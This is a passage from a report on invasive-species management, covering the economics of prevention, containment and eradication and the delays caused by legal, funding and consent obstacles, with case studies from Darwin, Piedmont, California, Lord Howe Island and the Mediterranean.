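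Many programmes begin as eradications and switch to containment or long-term control only when the invader proves too hard to remove, as happened with the emerald ash borer. Some governments choose in advance. Australia and New Zealand, for example, have response plans that commit them to eradicating foot-and-mouth disease if it arrives, because an established outbreak would close export markets. For invaders in lakes and rivers, Cacho (2005), in *Invasive Species in Aquatic Ecosystems*, recommends trying to contain the species first, while managers find out whether eradication is feasible.

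### The ratios on the invasion curve

Agencies often argue for early action by citing rates of return at different stages of the invasion curve. The Victorian Government's *Invasive Plants and Animals Policy Framework* (2010) lists returns of 100 dollars for each dollar spent on prevention, 25 on eradication, 5 to 10 on containment and 1 to 5 on "asset-based protection", which means controlling a widespread species only around things worth protecting.

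The framework gives no source for these four ratios. The accompanying text cites a model of weeds in the Australian grains industry, in which attacking highly invasive weeds while they were still scarce brought the greatest benefits. The model supports the order of the stages, at least for such weeds, but the ratios do not come from it. An earlier report, quoted by a Senate inquiry in the Parliament of Australia's *Cost of responding to invasive species* (2004), had already ranked prevention above eradication and eradication above containment. That report put the public's return at no more than $3.70 for each dollar invested in managing weeds and pests.

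Later publications have changed what the ratios mean. The *Eastern Region Pest Animal Strategy 2020–2030*, also from Victoria, labels them "indicative only". The Invasive Species Centre, a Canadian organisation, claims in *Invasive species and stages of management* that prevention brings returns up to 100 times higher than managing a species after it arrives. On the Victorian figures, prevention returns only four times as much as eradication and 10 to 20 times as much as containment. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, reproduces the centre's curve to make the more cautious point that eradication becomes less likely and more expensive as a species spreads.

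The evidence is better for returns on Australia's biosecurity system as a whole, which includes border inspection, surveillance and responses to outbreaks. Bland, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Allocation*, simulated 40 groups of pests and diseases over 50 years. Without the system, the pests and diseases would do about 672 billion Australian dollars of damage. The system would cost 10 billion and reduce the damage to 347 billion. The average return is about 30 to 1, with a 95 percent interval of 15 to 45. Prevention alone might have a higher return, but 100 to 1 would be more than twice the top of that interval.

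New Zealand's campaigns against forest moths provide a rough check on the 25 to 1 ratio for eradication. *Eradication of invasive forest insects* (Brockerhoff, Liebhold and colleagues, 2010) gives the cost of each campaign and the damage that officials expected over 20 years if the moth stayed. The last column of the table shows the damage divided by the cost.

| Moth | Years | Cost (NZ$ million) | Expected damage (NZ$ million) | Damage avoided per dollar |
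|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-spotted tussock moth | 1996–98 | 12 | 25–177 | 2–15 |
| Gum leaf skeletoniser, Mount Maunganui | 1997–98 | 4 | 101–142 | 25–36 |
| Painted apple moth | 1999–2006 | 65 | 58–356 | 0.9–5 |
| Fall webworm | 2003–06 | 7 | 19–83 | 3–12 |
| Hokkaido gypsy moth | 2003–05 | 6 | 3–291 | 0.5–49 |
| Gum leaf skeletoniser, Auckland | Not attempted | 120 | 101–142 | 0.8–1.2 |

The five campaigns that went ahead all succeeded. Together they cost 94 million dollars and avoided between 206 million and just over a billion dollars of damage, a return of 2 to 11 dollars for each dollar spent. The true return was probably higher, because the estimates leave out some damage that has no market price. But an agency deciding whether to start a campaign has to allow for the chance of failure, which lowers the expected return. Most of the uncertainty comes from the damage estimates, which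 for the Hokkaido gypsy moth differ by a factor of nearly 100.

The ratios also reflect the stage of the invasion, not just the merits of each method. Hester, Odom and colleagues (2004), in *Eradication of Exotic Weeds in Australia*, note that returns decline mainly because a weed tackled later is more widespread and has already done more damage. A manager facing a widespread weed cannot get the return that comes from eradicating a small infestation. Some late responses still give high returns. The Victorian Government reports that Australia's biological control of weeds since 1903 has returned about 23 dollars per dollar spent, almost the same as its figure for eradication.

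An agency cannot use a high average return to decide how much more to spend, either. Bland and colleagues give the example of inspecting air freight for an insect pest. Inspectors start with the containers most likely to be contaminated, so each extra inspection finds less for the same cost. A prevention budget could therefore have an average return of 30 to 1 even if the last dollar spent returned less than a dollar.

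### Models of prevention and spread

Economists have tried to replace such rules of thumb with models that weigh spending against damage. In *An ounce of prevention or a pound of cure*, Leung, Lodge and colleagues (2002) compared prevention with later control for zebra mussels, which clog the water intakes of power plants. They estimated that society could justify spending up to US$324,000 a year to keep the mussels out of one lake with a power plant. By comparison, the US Fish and Wildlife Service spent $825,000 in 2001 on managing aquatic invaders in all US lakes.

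A simplified case illustrates the trade-off. Suppose that an invasion would do damage worth *d* a year for ever, that its yearly chance of happening is *q*₁ without prevention and *q*₂ with it, and that the discount rate is *r*. The most that prevention is worth each year is then

*d* · (*q*₁ − *q*₂) / (*r* + *q*₁).

If an invasion would cause 500,000 dollars of damage a year, prevention cuts the annual risk of invasion from 10 to 5 percent, and the discount rate is 5 percent, then prevention is worth up to about 167,000 dollars a year. Prevention mostly delays invasion, because a lake that escapes this year can still be invaded next year.

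Sharov and Liebhold (1998), in *Bioeconomics of managing the spread of exotic pest species with barrier zones*, studied how to manage an invader that has already arrived, with the gypsy moth in the United States as their main case. Managers can treat a strip along the edge of the infested area to slow the moths' advance, stop it, or push it back until none remain. Fletcher, Westcott and colleagues (2015), in *Managing breaches of containment and eradication of invasive plant populations*, reported that as the infested area grew, the cheapest strategy changed from eradication to slowing the spread, and finally to doing nothing.

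Stopping an invasion front, rather than slowing it or pushing it back, makes sense only if the cost of protecting the next square kilometre jumps where the front stops, for instance at a strait or mountain range that is cheap to defend. In a simple case, suppose that each infested square kilometre suffers 1,000 dollars of damage a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, keeping one square kilometre free forever is worth 20,000 dollars, so managers should hold back the front until the next square kilometre costs more than that. If the cost reaches 20,000 dollars while the front is still advancing, they should only slow it. If the cost is still below 20,000 dollars when the front stops, they should go on to reclaim infested land, which is worth just as much.

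Slowing the spread also becomes less valuable as the invader fills its habitat, because less uninvaded ground remains to protect. At some point the benefit no longer covers the cost of the barrier.

Epanchin-Niell and Hastings (2010) reviewed models for choosing between eradication, containment and long-term control in *Controlling established invaders*. They found that managers need to know how the population spreads, how much control costs and how much the damage costs. Damage to native ecosystems is usually the hardest to price. If managers leave it out, the models will underestimate how much control is justified.

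### When containment is cheaper than eradication

Fletcher and colleagues reduced the choice for weeds to a single formula. Weeds occupy a circle of radius *R*, and their seeds fall in a surrounding buffer of width *w*. To eradicate the weed, crews must search the circle and the buffer every year for *s* years, until the last seeds in the soil have died. To contain it, they search only the buffer, but they have to do so for ever. If both kinds of searching cost the same per square metre, the two strategies have the same total cost, discounted at rate *r*, when

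*R* = *w* / ((1 + *r*)^(*s*/2) − 1).

Eradication is cheaper than containment only for infestations below a break-even size. With a buffer of 100 metres, seeds that last 5 years and a discount rate of 5 percent, the break-even radius is about 770 metres, an area of 187 hectares. If the seeds last 20 years, the break-even area is only about 8 hectares, because crews must search the whole circle for much longer. If the seeds last 5 years but travel 500 metres, it is about 4,700 hectares, because a wide buffer makes containment expensive.

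The formula helps explain why containment is often a poor fallback. In 2000 Australia published national plans for its 20 worst weeds, and 18 of the plans mentioned containment. Reviewers added it to the other two in 2012. Fletcher and colleagues examined six ways a campaign can be breached. If a weed sets seed in the buffer or just beyond it, the occupied circle grows, which may make containment cheaper than eradication if their costs were already close. If managers have underestimated how far the seeds travel, they must widen the buffer, which favours eradication. A plant that sets seed far away requires a separate eradication under either strategy, so it does not affect the choice.

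The model ignores the damage the weed keeps doing inside the contained circle, so it underestimates the cost of containment. It also counts the cost of only one breach, but a containment zone that has to hold forever will probably be breached more than once, whereas an eradication campaign can end before that happens.

### How cost grows with area

The formula assumes that cost is proportional to the area searched. In real campaigns, costs rise more slowly than that. For the insect programmes in their database, Tobin and colleagues fitted the equation

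log₁₀(cost) = −0.254 + 0.416 · log₁₀(area),

with cost in millions of 2005 US dollars and area in square kilometres. A campaign over 1 square kilometre costs about 0.6 million dollars and one over 1,000 square kilometres about 10 million. The second campaign covers 1,000 times the area for about 18 times the money. The number 0.416 is the exponent, so cost grows as area^0.416, and doubling the area adds only a third to the cost.

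The cost of eradicating mammals rises much more steeply with area. Researchers compared removals from islands and from mainland northern Europe and found that the cost per square kilometre fell by about 10 percent with each doubling of the area. Doubling the area therefore multiplies the total cost by about 1.8, an exponent of about 0.85. Weed eradications in California followed roughly the same relationship. Aquatic weeds cost more to eradicate than land plants over comparable areas. The campaign against the American ruddy duck covered six European countries and cost much less than its size would suggest.

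Australian weed programmes give an intermediate result. Among completed eradications, Hester and colleagues found average spending of 18,000 Australian dollars per hectare on infestations of about half a hectare, 2,664 dollars on one of 50 hectares and 225 dollars on one of about 2,200 hectares. Across that range, total spending rose roughly in proportion to area raised to the power 0.48. This estimate is based on very few programmes, run decades apart, and is not adjusted for inflation.

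The two main exponents differ partly because small insect campaigns have large fixed costs. In New Zealand, even moth infestations of 100 to 2,000 hectares cost about 4 to 7 million dollars each to eradicate. According to Brockerhoff and colleagues, this paid for risk assessment, surveys, public communication and research as well as treatment. The costs other than treatment do not grow in proportion to area, so total cost rises less steeply as infestations get larger. Mammal campaigns have fixed costs too, but trappers and helicopters still have to cover nearly all the ground.

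The recorded areas also measure different things, because the insect figure can include quarantined land that nobody treated. Random errors in the recorded areas would make the fitted exponent smaller than the true one. These errors would distort the mammal and plant exponent less, because those data cover areas that differ by a factor of ten billion.

Another explanation is that some large campaigns spent too little. Hester and colleagues argue that infestations above 1,000 hectares could technically be eradicated, but would need more work per hectare than agencies have usually provided. If so, an exponent fitted to past spending reflects the budgets agencies could get, which may be well below the cost of success. This problem is more likely to affect the insect exponent, because the mammal figures come mainly from successful removals.

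### How the exponent changes the advice

A simple rule shows how much the difference matters. Containing an infestation at a yearly cost of *c* for ever has a present value of *c*/*r*. An attempt at eradication costs *E* and succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the agency still has to pay for containment, so the expected cost is *E* + (1 − *p*)*c*/*r*. This is less than *c*/*r* when

*E* < *p* · *c*/*r*.

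The table assumes that containing 1 square kilometre costs 100,000 dollars a year, that the cost grows with the length of the perimeter (as area^0.5), and that the discount rate is 5 percent. Both eradication curves start from the insect figure of 0.56 million dollars at 1 square kilometre, so that they differ only in their exponent. The last two columns give the chance of success at which eradication breaks even, which is *E* divided by *c*/*r*.

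| Area (km²) | Containment for ever ($ million) | Eradication, exponent 0.416 ($ million) | Eradication, exponent 0.85 ($ million) | Break-even chance, 0.416 | Break-even chance, 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 28% | 28% |
| 10 | 6.3 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 23% | 62% |
| 100 | 20 | 3.8 | 28 | 19% | Never |
| 1,000 | 63 | 9.9 | 198 | 16% | Never |

With the insect exponent, eradication becomes a better choice as the infestation grows, because its cost rises more slowly than the cost of guarding the perimeter. At 1,000 square kilometres, a 20 percent chance of success would justify an attempt. With the mammal exponent, eradicating an infestation of 100 square kilometres would cost more than containing it forever, even if success were certain. If the chance of success were 80 percent at every size, containment would become the better choice above about 20 square kilometres.

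The advice depends on whether the exponent for eradication is above or below the exponent for containment. Neither is known precisely, and the containment exponent of 0.5 is a geometric assumption. An irregular boundary or many satellite populations would make containment more expensive. The chance of successful eradication also falls as the area grows, but in the insect record an 80 percent chance at 1 square kilometre falls only to about 65 percent at 1,000, far above the break-even chance of 16 percent.

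Counting the damage inside the contained area can reverse the choice implied by the mammal exponent. If the invader does 10,000 dollars of damage a year on each square kilometre it occupies (100 dollars per hectare), the present cost of containment at 1,000 square kilometres rises by 200 million dollars. With an 80 percent chance of success, eradication would then be the better choice at every size in the table. Damage becomes the largest cost for big infestations because it grows in direct proportion to area, faster than either estimate of the cost of eradication. At 1,000 square kilometres, though, the margin is narrow, and a 65 percent chance of success would make containment cheaper again.

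The choice also depends on the discount rate. Bland and colleagues recommend 3 percent for environmental assets and 5 percent for financial ones. At 3 percent, each figure for perpetual containment in the table would be two thirds higher, and eradication would look better by comparison. A high rate favours containment because it gives less weight to later costs.

### The cost of delay

The area of an invasion that spreads outward at a constant speed grows with the square of time, so the cost of eradicating it grows as its age to the power 0.83 with the insect exponent and 1.7 with the mammal exponent. Waiting from year 1 to year 2 multiplies the cost by 1.8 for insects and 3.2 for mammals, while waiting from year 20 to year 21 adds 4 and 9 percent.

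By this calculation, the added cost of waiting eventually falls below the interest saved by postponing the expense. At a 5 percent discount rate, this happens after about 17 years with the insect exponent and 34 years with the mammal exponent. The calculation leaves out the damage done in the meantime and the falling chance of success, so it is not enough to justify putting off the eradication of old invasions. It also assumes that the invader has no satellite populations.

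The gum leaf skeletoniser shows how quickly the chance to eradicate a species can pass. New Zealand eradicated this Australian moth, whose caterpillars eat eucalyptus leaves, from Mount Maunganui in 1997–98 for 4 million dollars. When officials assessed an infestation in Auckland in 2003, they expected the same damage as before but estimated that eradication would cost 90 to 150 million dollars. They decided not to try. The infestations were in different places, so the two figures do not show how much each year of delay adds to the cost.

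Researchers using InvaCost, a database of published figures on what invasions cost, made the broadest estimate of the cost of delay. They found that management began on average 11 years after the first reported damage, and estimated that these delays had cost the world 1.2 trillion dollars more than if every country had acted immediately. That estimated loss equals nearly 300 years of management spending at the 2010s rate of about 4.2 billion dollars a year.

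That total is much less certain than the finding that agencies act late. The researchers had to model what would have happened if every agency had acted at once, and the answer depends on how much damage they assume early action would prevent. The records are also uneven, with 84 percent of management spending in North America and Oceania. Measuring delay from the first reported damage leaves out the years when an invader spread unnoticed. But some delays may have been reasonable, because most newly arrived species do little harm and agencies cannot afford to act against all of them.

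Governments also spend more on management once the damage has risen, so they often start when eradication is already expensive. Ahmed and colleagues (2021) suggest several reasons. Prevention can look like a riskier use of money because it is hard to predict whether a species will invade or whether the measures will work. If no one has estimated the damage from doing nothing, officials may implicitly treat it as zero, particularly when the harm is to ecosystems. The people who would suffer the damage are also often not the ones who pay to prevent it, so an agency has to make a strong case for spending money immediately.

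## Getting legal authority and public consent in time

An agency that decides to eradicate an invader also needs the legal authority to do it. Crews have to enter other people's land and use poison or kill animals. Officials have to stop the movement of boats, plants or pets that might carry the invader, and they need money before the next annual budget. If the law does not already provide for all this, the agency has to get the authority and money while the invader spreads.

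Problems with consent, legal authority and funding have delayed eradication campaigns. Private owners in Italy have kept squirrel trappers out for months or permanently, and an Italian court case over killing squirrels stopped a removal for three years. In California, a judge halted spraying against a moth because the state had skipped an environmental review. Australia's fire ant programme has been delayed while governments negotiated its next budget. In 2007, the committee of the Bern Convention, a European wildlife treaty, asked Italy to ban the trade in grey squirrels. The ban took effect in 2013, according to Italy's Ministry of the Environment's *Eradication and trade of the American grey squirrel (Sciurus carolinensis)* (2015). French and Monegasque agencies argued over who was responsible for the seaweed *Caulerpa taxifolia* while it spread.

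### The black-striped mussel in Darwin

Australia's Northern Territory obtained the powers it needed within days. In late March 1999, surveyors found the black-striped mussel in the port of Darwin, where they had found none in a survey the previous August. Within a week, the territory's government had declared a state of natural disaster and quarantined the port's marinas, according to Taxonomy Australia, a programme of the Australian Academy of Science. Treatment of the 12.5-hectare Cullen Bay marina ran from 3 to 22 April.

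Crews first used chlorine, which failed because wet-season rain diluted it, so they switched to copper sulphate, which worked. If each chemical had needed its own public review, the switch could have taken months. The last known mussel was dead within a few weeks. The Northern Territory Government's *Aquatic pest eradications* puts the cost of the response to the territory at more than 2.2 million Australian dollars. Darwin's latest survey found no newly introduced marine pests, according to the government's *Marine pest survey 2025 report released*.

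Besides acting quickly, crews could close Cullen Bay off from the harbour because it is an artificial basin with a lock. McEnnulty, in *A review of rapid response options*, credits research into controlling the zebra mussel, a close relative, with helping the response. Few people had any reason to defend the invading mussel. Nobody had time to study the poison's long-term effects beforehand, but a government can more easily justify going ahead without that study in a dredged marina than in a natural bay.

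### Grey squirrels in northern Italy

The American grey squirrel replaces Europe's native red squirrel, mainly by outcompeting it for food. It arrived in Piedmont, in north-western Italy, in 1948. By summer 1996 about 2,500 grey squirrels occupied some 350 square kilometres south of Turin, according to *Grey squirrel Sciurus carolinensis management in Italy* (Wauters, Gurnell and colleagues, 1997). Italy's National Wildlife Institute wanted to eradicate them and began with a trial in Racconigi, a fenced park with an estimated 350 squirrels.

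The institute discussed the plan with conservation and animal rights groups, and agreed to test an anaesthetic that would reduce the animals' stress before trappers killed them. Work began in May 1997, and trappers removed 188 squirrels in about ten days. In June three animal rights groups took the institute's director and the project's coordinator, Piero Genovesi, to court, and the trial eradication stopped.

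The main legal question was whether the eradication trial counted as research or pest control. The institute could do wildlife research without a permit, but it had no power to run pest control. The groups argued that killing about 200 animals was pest control. They also alleged cruelty, because trappers had killed two nursing females, and damage to state property, because wildlife in Italy belongs to the state. In December 1999 a judge convicted both men of illegal hunting and cruelty but cleared them of damaging state property (Genovesi 2000, *The grey squirrel in Italy*). *Spread and attempted eradication of the grey squirrel (Sciurus carolinensis) in Italy* (Bertolino and Genovesi 2003) dates their successful appeal to July 2000, but *Biotic invasions in Europe* (Genovesi 2002) dates the end of the case to 2001.

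By the winter of 1999–2000 the squirrels occupied 880 square kilometres, and Genovesi blamed the suspension for making eradication impracticable. He knew the case better than anyone, but he was also a defendant. The range data allow a partial check of his claim. The figures for 1990 and 2010 come from *A grey future for Europe* (Bertolino, Cordero di Montezemolo et al., 2013). The last column gives the radius of a circle with the same area.

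| Date | Range (km²) | Equivalent radius (km) |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 220 | 8.4 |
| Summer 1996 | 350 | 10.6 |
| Winter 1999–2000 | 880 | 16.7 |
| 2010 | 2,016 | 25.3 |

The recorded range grew two and a half times in three and a half years, but the 1996 figure may be too low. The figures for 1990, 2000 and 2010 fit an edge advancing at a constant speed of about 0.85 kilometres a year, and the 1996 figure falls well below that trend. At that speed, the squirrels would have occupied about 640 square kilometres when the trial stopped and about 890 three years later, an increase of 40 percent. The 1996 surveyors checked 61 of 125 woods, mostly for nests and feeding signs, whereas the 1999 survey used tubes that collect hairs from passing squirrels, so it may have found animals that the earlier survey missed. Three points are weak evidence for a constant speed, though, and the spread may have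 accelerated.

The delay probably mattered more because of where the squirrels went. In 1996 they lived on a farmed plain where the woods averaged about a kilometre apart, so crews could have cleared each wood almost as if it were an island. The nearest continuous forest, in the Alps and the Barolo hills, was at least seven kilometres beyond their range. By 2000 they had reached the edge of the Alps. Waiting removed a boundary that would have made eradication easier, as with the retreating glaciers on South Georgia.

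The lawsuit does not fully explain the failure. The squirrels had been spreading for almost 50 years before the trial removal, which had removed only about one in 13 of them and had not yet tested how hard the last ones would be to catch. After the acquittal, national guidelines concluded that eradication was still possible if the state provided special legal powers and substantial money, but it did not provide them. *Introduction of the American grey squirrel (Sciurus carolinensis) in Europe* (Bertolino, 2008) gives political, social and logistical reasons for abandoning eradication in Piedmont. It adds that a 2006 plan to remove a separate population along the Ticino river was still under consideration two years later. By the time an EU-funded project started work in Piedmont, the squirrels' range exceeded 2,000 square kilometres and managers aimed only for control, according to Regions4's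 *EC-SQUARE* (2019).

The opponents were right that the institute's authority was unclear, or at least unclear enough for one judge to convict. Their concern for the animals' welfare was also reasonable, since the young of a trapped mother may starve in the nest. Red squirrels disappeared from 62 percent of the map squares in the Piedmont study between 1970 and 2010, which contradicts the claim by some critics of later removals that grey squirrels did not threaten red ones at all.

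### When one owner refuses

Later squirrel projects had firmer legal backing but were still refused access to private land. Bertolino, Vimercati and colleagues (2021), in *Restricted access to private properties limits management of invasive alien species*, describe three cases, including one in the Adda valley in Lombardy. Trappers there had cleared three neighbouring areas by 2014. In a fourth, the owner of a six-hectare park used for weddings refused to let them in, because the squirrels were an attraction for guests. The park made up 2.3 percent of the area. Squirrels from the fourth area moved back into one of the cleared areas, and the near-eradication became a permanent trapping programme.

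Near Lake Como, an international foundation owned the land where at least 60 percent of a small new squirrel population lived. It refused entry, citing its guests' security and privacy, even after two American squirrel researchers wrote in support of the project. Neighbours who might have cooperated then saw no point in doing so, and the eradication never started. In the Umbrian city of Perugia, a financial institution's refusal delayed trapping in one district by 15 months. Crews eventually set traps along public roads, which took much more time because they had to keep checking the traps during the day.

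Bertolino and colleagues also reviewed 29 papers that dealt with access to private land, and 26 reported difficulties. The researchers searched for terms such as "restricted access", and projects that had no trouble rarely mention the subject, so the review can't show how often owners refuse. In many cases, owners refused amid general mistrust of a project that had done little to involve local people. The review recommends working with residents from the start, backed by laws that can compel owners to allow access. Stellenbosch University's (2021) summary of the review describes compulsion as a last resort.

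### The light brown apple moth in California

In 2006, an entomologist caught a light brown apple moth at his home in Berkeley. The species is native to Australia, and its caterpillars feed on hundreds of kinds of plant. Specialists confirmed its identity in March 2007, and within months traps were catching the moth around San Francisco Bay and down the coast to Monterey. The US Department of Agriculture released about $75 million in emergency funds, so money was not the obstacle. Between September and November 2007, aircraft sprayed towns in Monterey and Santa Cruz counties with capsules of synthetic pheromone to disrupt mating.

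California normally requires an environmental review before such a project, but the state had claimed an exemption for emergencies. Residents and local governments sued. In April 2008 a Santa Cruz judge ruled that the state had not shown there was an emergency, and halted the spraying until the state completed a review. That June officials abandoned aerial spraying over towns and turned to releasing sterile moths. By 2010 they had given up on eradication, and the moth had spread to more counties along the coast. The federal government lifted its quarantine in 2021.

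Opponents raised four main objections, and events supported most of them:

- **Health.** Several hundred people reported symptoms such as coughing and irritated eyes after the spraying. State health officials could neither establish a link nor rule one out.
- **Consultation.** The manufacturer at first treated some of the spray's ingredients as a trade secret, so residents could not judge the risk for themselves. The court agreed that the state owed them a review.
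- **Harm.** Critics pointed out that growers in New Zealand, where the moth has long been established, treat it as a manageable pest. Damage to Californian crops stayed well below official forecasts.
- **Feasibility.** Entomologists including James Carey of the University of California, Davis, argued that a moth found over so large an area must have been there for years and that nobody could eradicate it.

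The feasibility objection is the hardest to judge, because the court stopped the campaign before it could succeed or fail. Mating disruption works best against sparse populations, and by 2007 the moth was common in parts of its range. The delay may have lost California a chance of eradication, but probably only a small one. The stronger criticism is that the state could have started its environmental review in March 2007, as a precaution, while it made other plans.

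### Rodents on Lord Howe Island

Lord Howe Island, about 600 kilometres off eastern Australia, covers 1,455 hectares and has about 350 residents. Ship rats came ashore from a grounded steamer in 1918 and drove several native birds to extinction. A 2001 study concluded that eradicating the rats and mice was feasible, but baiting did not begin until 2019.

Residents feared for their children, pets and livestock, and for the island's tourist trade. Others doubted that crews could reach every rodent among houses, sheds and kitchens. In a 2015 vote, only 52 percent supported going ahead. The dispute accounts for only part of the 18 years. Governments did not grant the 9 million Australian dollars until 2012, and the baiting planned for 2018 was delayed a year because the permits were not ready.

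Rats had filled the island decades earlier, so this delay did not make the task larger, but it allowed another 18 years of damage to native wildlife. The planners used some of that time to test whether woodhens and currawongs, another native bird, would tolerate captivity, and to arrange for workers to set bait by hand and in boxes around homes while helicopters dropped it over the mountains.

The opponents were right about the risk to wildlife, which is why keepers moved the woodhens into pens. The doubts about feasibility also had some basis, as residents found live rats in April 2021 that had either survived the baiting or arrived afterwards. Crews killed dozens more with traps, dogs and fresh bait before the sightings stopped. If residents had been unwilling to report rats, the island might have lost most of the gains from the baiting.

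### How much delay explains

Speed was only one reason the outcomes in Darwin and Piedmont differed. The mussels in Darwin were in a basin that crews could seal and poison, while the squirrels in Piedmont were scattered over hundreds of square kilometres and many people liked them. If the Darwin authorities had waited three years, the mussel would probably have spread far beyond the marinas on boat hulls. Even if the Italian trial had continued, the institute would have needed money, access to private land and legal authority to work across the whole region.

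People also tend to retell cases in which a lawsuit preceded a failure, because these make more memorable warnings than campaigns that negotiated for a year and then succeeded. A fair test would compare many campaigns with and without serious opposition, but the data for that do not exist. Besides gaps in cost and staffing data, Pluess and colleagues found that agencies rarely publish, or even record internally, how motivated workers were or how much the community supported a campaign.

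### What engagement and advance agreements achieve

Consultation alone does not prevent a lawsuit. The Italian institute consulted its critics in 1997, and they sued anyway. Later Italian projects did better by also changing the method and the legal procedure. According to the ministry, the new authorisations survived three appeals to a regional court and two to Italy's highest administrative court. The ministry also reports that the press at first questioned whether grey squirrels harmed red ones but later accepted that they did. However, the ministry was assessing its own project, and favourable articles do not prove that residents changed their minds.

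In a park in Genoa, where visitors were fond of the squirrels, veterinarians sterilised them instead of killing them. This avoided the strongest objection but took much more labour. ISPRA, Italy's environmental research institute, compared the removal of the first 188 squirrels at Racconigi and in Genoa. Two people needed 8 days at Racconigi, and four people needed 60 days in Genoa, or 15 times as many person-days. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the extra labour of sterilisation, because 188 squirrels were about half of the Racconigi population but nearly all of Genoa's, and the last animals are the hardest to catch. By 2015 the ministry described the eradication in Genoa as almost complete. The method suits a small, isolated population, but it would have been far too slow for the whole of Piedmont.

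Australian governments and farm industries have also agreed in advance how to share the cost of eradication, signing an agreement for animal diseases in 2002 and one for plant pests in 2005. The plant agreement divides pests into four categories according to who benefits from eradication. Governments pay the full cost for pests that mainly threaten the public or the environment, and 80, 50 or 20 percent for the others, with industry paying the rest. Growers whose healthy crops are destroyed in a campaign can receive compensation, which gives them less reason to hide an infestation. In 2012 governments added an agreement for pests that mainly harm the environment.

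These deeds settle in advance who will pay, but the parties still have to agree each time that eradication is feasible and worth the cost. There is little direct evidence of how much time the deeds save or whether they raise success rates. Pluess and colleagues found that campaigns in man-made habitats generally did well in Australasia, but their data end in 2009, so many of those campaigns began before the deeds existed. Success could also reflect Australia and New Zealand's strict borders and long experience with eradication, and the parties to a deed fund only the campaigns they expect to succeed.

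## Carrying out a rapid response: the seaweed Caulerpa taxifolia

In June 2000, divers found the tropical seaweed *Caulerpa taxifolia* in a lagoon near San Diego. California had no cost-sharing deed, but crews began killing the seaweed 17 days later, and officials declared it eradicated in 2006. In the Mediterranean, the same strain had spread from a patch of one square metre in 1984 to six countries by 2000.

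### Regrowth from fragments

*Caulerpa taxifolia* is a green alga with feathery fronds that rise from a runner creeping along the seabed. The plant has no internal cell walls, but it can seal a wound in less than a minute, so broken pieces often survive. Walters's *Ecology and Management of the Invasive Marine Macroalga Caulerpa taxifolia* reports laboratory tests in which pieces of frond only 4 millimetres long put out new growth and every 20-millimetre piece survived. Cutting or raking the alga can therefore multiply it, and so can boating. In Australian tests, 82 percent of the anchors lowered into a bed broke plants apart. According to the Center for Invasive Species Research's *Caulerpa taxifolia*, the invasive strain can live for up to ten days out of water if it stays moist. That is long enough for a yacht to carry it to another country in an anchor locker.

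The alga's way of reproducing also makes part of eradication easier. Researchers have found only male gametes in the Mediterranean, so the alga spreads there only by fragments, and it has no known equivalent of a seed bank. It dies in water at about 9 to 10°C. In Japan, the alga escaped from an aquarium through a discharge pipe, and the colonies that staff saw on the seabed in 1992 and 1994 disappeared over the following winters.

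### The Mediterranean after 1984

The Mediterranean invasion began below Monaco's Oceanographic Museum, which kept the alga in its tanks. A patch of about one square metre found there in 1984 had grown to a hectare by 1989, according to Ocean Conservancy's *Caulerpa taxifolia* (2016). The figures for 1990 to 1992 come from Zientzia.eus' *Advance the Caulerpa Taxifolia*, and the 1997 figure comes from *Standardization proposal for the mapping of Caulerpa taxifolia expansion*.

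| Year | Area (hectares) |
|---|---|
| 1984 | 0.0001 |
| 1989 | 1 |
| End of 1990 | 3 |
| End of 1991 | 30 |
| End of 1992 | 427 |
| End of 1997 | More than 4,600 |
| End of 2000 | About 13,100 |

The area grew about sixfold a year between 1984 and 1989, which runners alone probably cannot explain. The IUCN, an international conservation body, gives the runners' top growth rate as 3.2 centimetres a day in summer, or about 4 metres between June and September. At that rate, a patch of one square metre would have covered only about 0.13 hectares after five summers. The rest probably came from fragments that settled nearby.

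Boats then carried fragments much farther. The recorded area grew about 13,000-fold between 1989 and 2000, whereas a single circle expanding at a constant speed would have grown about tenfold. By 1995 the alga had reached Majorca, Sicily and Croatia, but *On the origin of Caulerpa taxifolia in the Mediterranean Sea* (Meinesz and Boudouresque, 1996) estimated that more than 90 percent of the colonised area still lay within 10 kilometres of the first site.

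The later totals are for the whole area over which the alga was scattered, and it covered much less of the seabed. In 2000, for example, divers mapped an affected area of about 350 hectares off Sousse, Tunisia, and the alga covered half a hectare to one hectare of it.

*Green menance in a sea of red tape* (Farrar, 2000) describes how officials responded to reports of *Caulerpa taxifolia*. Alexandre Meinesz, a biologist at the University of Nice, dived at the site in August 1989 after a student told him about the alga. When he raised the alarm, the local authorities in France and Monaco each denied that the alga was in their waters. In spring 1990 he found it off the French coast, a kilometre from the first site, and reported it, but nobody acted. In April 1991 he took a scientific paper to Paris, where an official agreed that the alga was strange but told him the ministry had many other problems.

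Late that year, Meinesz's team worked out that the alga was reproducing asexually, so a ban on anchoring along the 2 kilometres of infested coast might have contained it. The authorities appointed four committees, while people in Monaco argued that the alga had arrived naturally from the Red Sea, that it did no harm to other species, or that it grew only in polluted water. When control work began, partly with the help of the French and Spanish navies, nobody had an overall plan, and the alga grew back where crews had cleared it.

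Farrar's account largely follows Meinesz, who was a party to the dispute. The officials' hesitation in 1989 was understandable, since most new arrivals do little harm and Meinesz himself had wondered whether the alga would die that winter. Their failure to ban anchoring in 1991 is harder to defend, because a ban would have been a minor inconvenience even if the alga had turned out to be harmless.

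NEMESIS's *Species Regional Summary*, part of a database of introduced marine species, records a decline in the alga along Italy's Ligurian coast between 2008 and 2013. By then, eradication had long been infeasible.

### California's first 17 days

On 12 June 2000, divers mapping native eelgrass for a power company found the alga in Agua Hedionda Lagoon, about 50 kilometres north of San Diego. Their leader realised that it did not belong there and told the state's agriculture department, and specialists were examining specimens within three days. State and federal agencies met on 15 and 18 June, confirmed the species and agreed to eradicate it. Treatment began on 29 June. Woodfield's *Noxious Seaweed Found in Southern California Coastal Waters* reports that press coverage in July led to the discovery of a second infestation in Huntington Harbour, south-east of Los Angeles.

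Some of this speed was luck, because the divers were already working in the lagoon and could start treating the alga at once. But officials were also prepared. The United States had listed the alga as a noxious weed in 1999, and an English translation of Meinesz's book about the alga in the Mediterranean had just appeared. Anderson, in *California's reaction to Caulerpa taxifolia*, thinks that officials' awareness of the alga saved weeks or months.

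The San Diego Regional Water Quality Control Board, a state agency that regulates pollution, treated the alga like an oil spill. This released $100,000 from an emergency clean-up fund almost immediately and allowed the board to issue permits. Cabrillo Power, which drew cooling water from the lagoon, contributed about the same amount.

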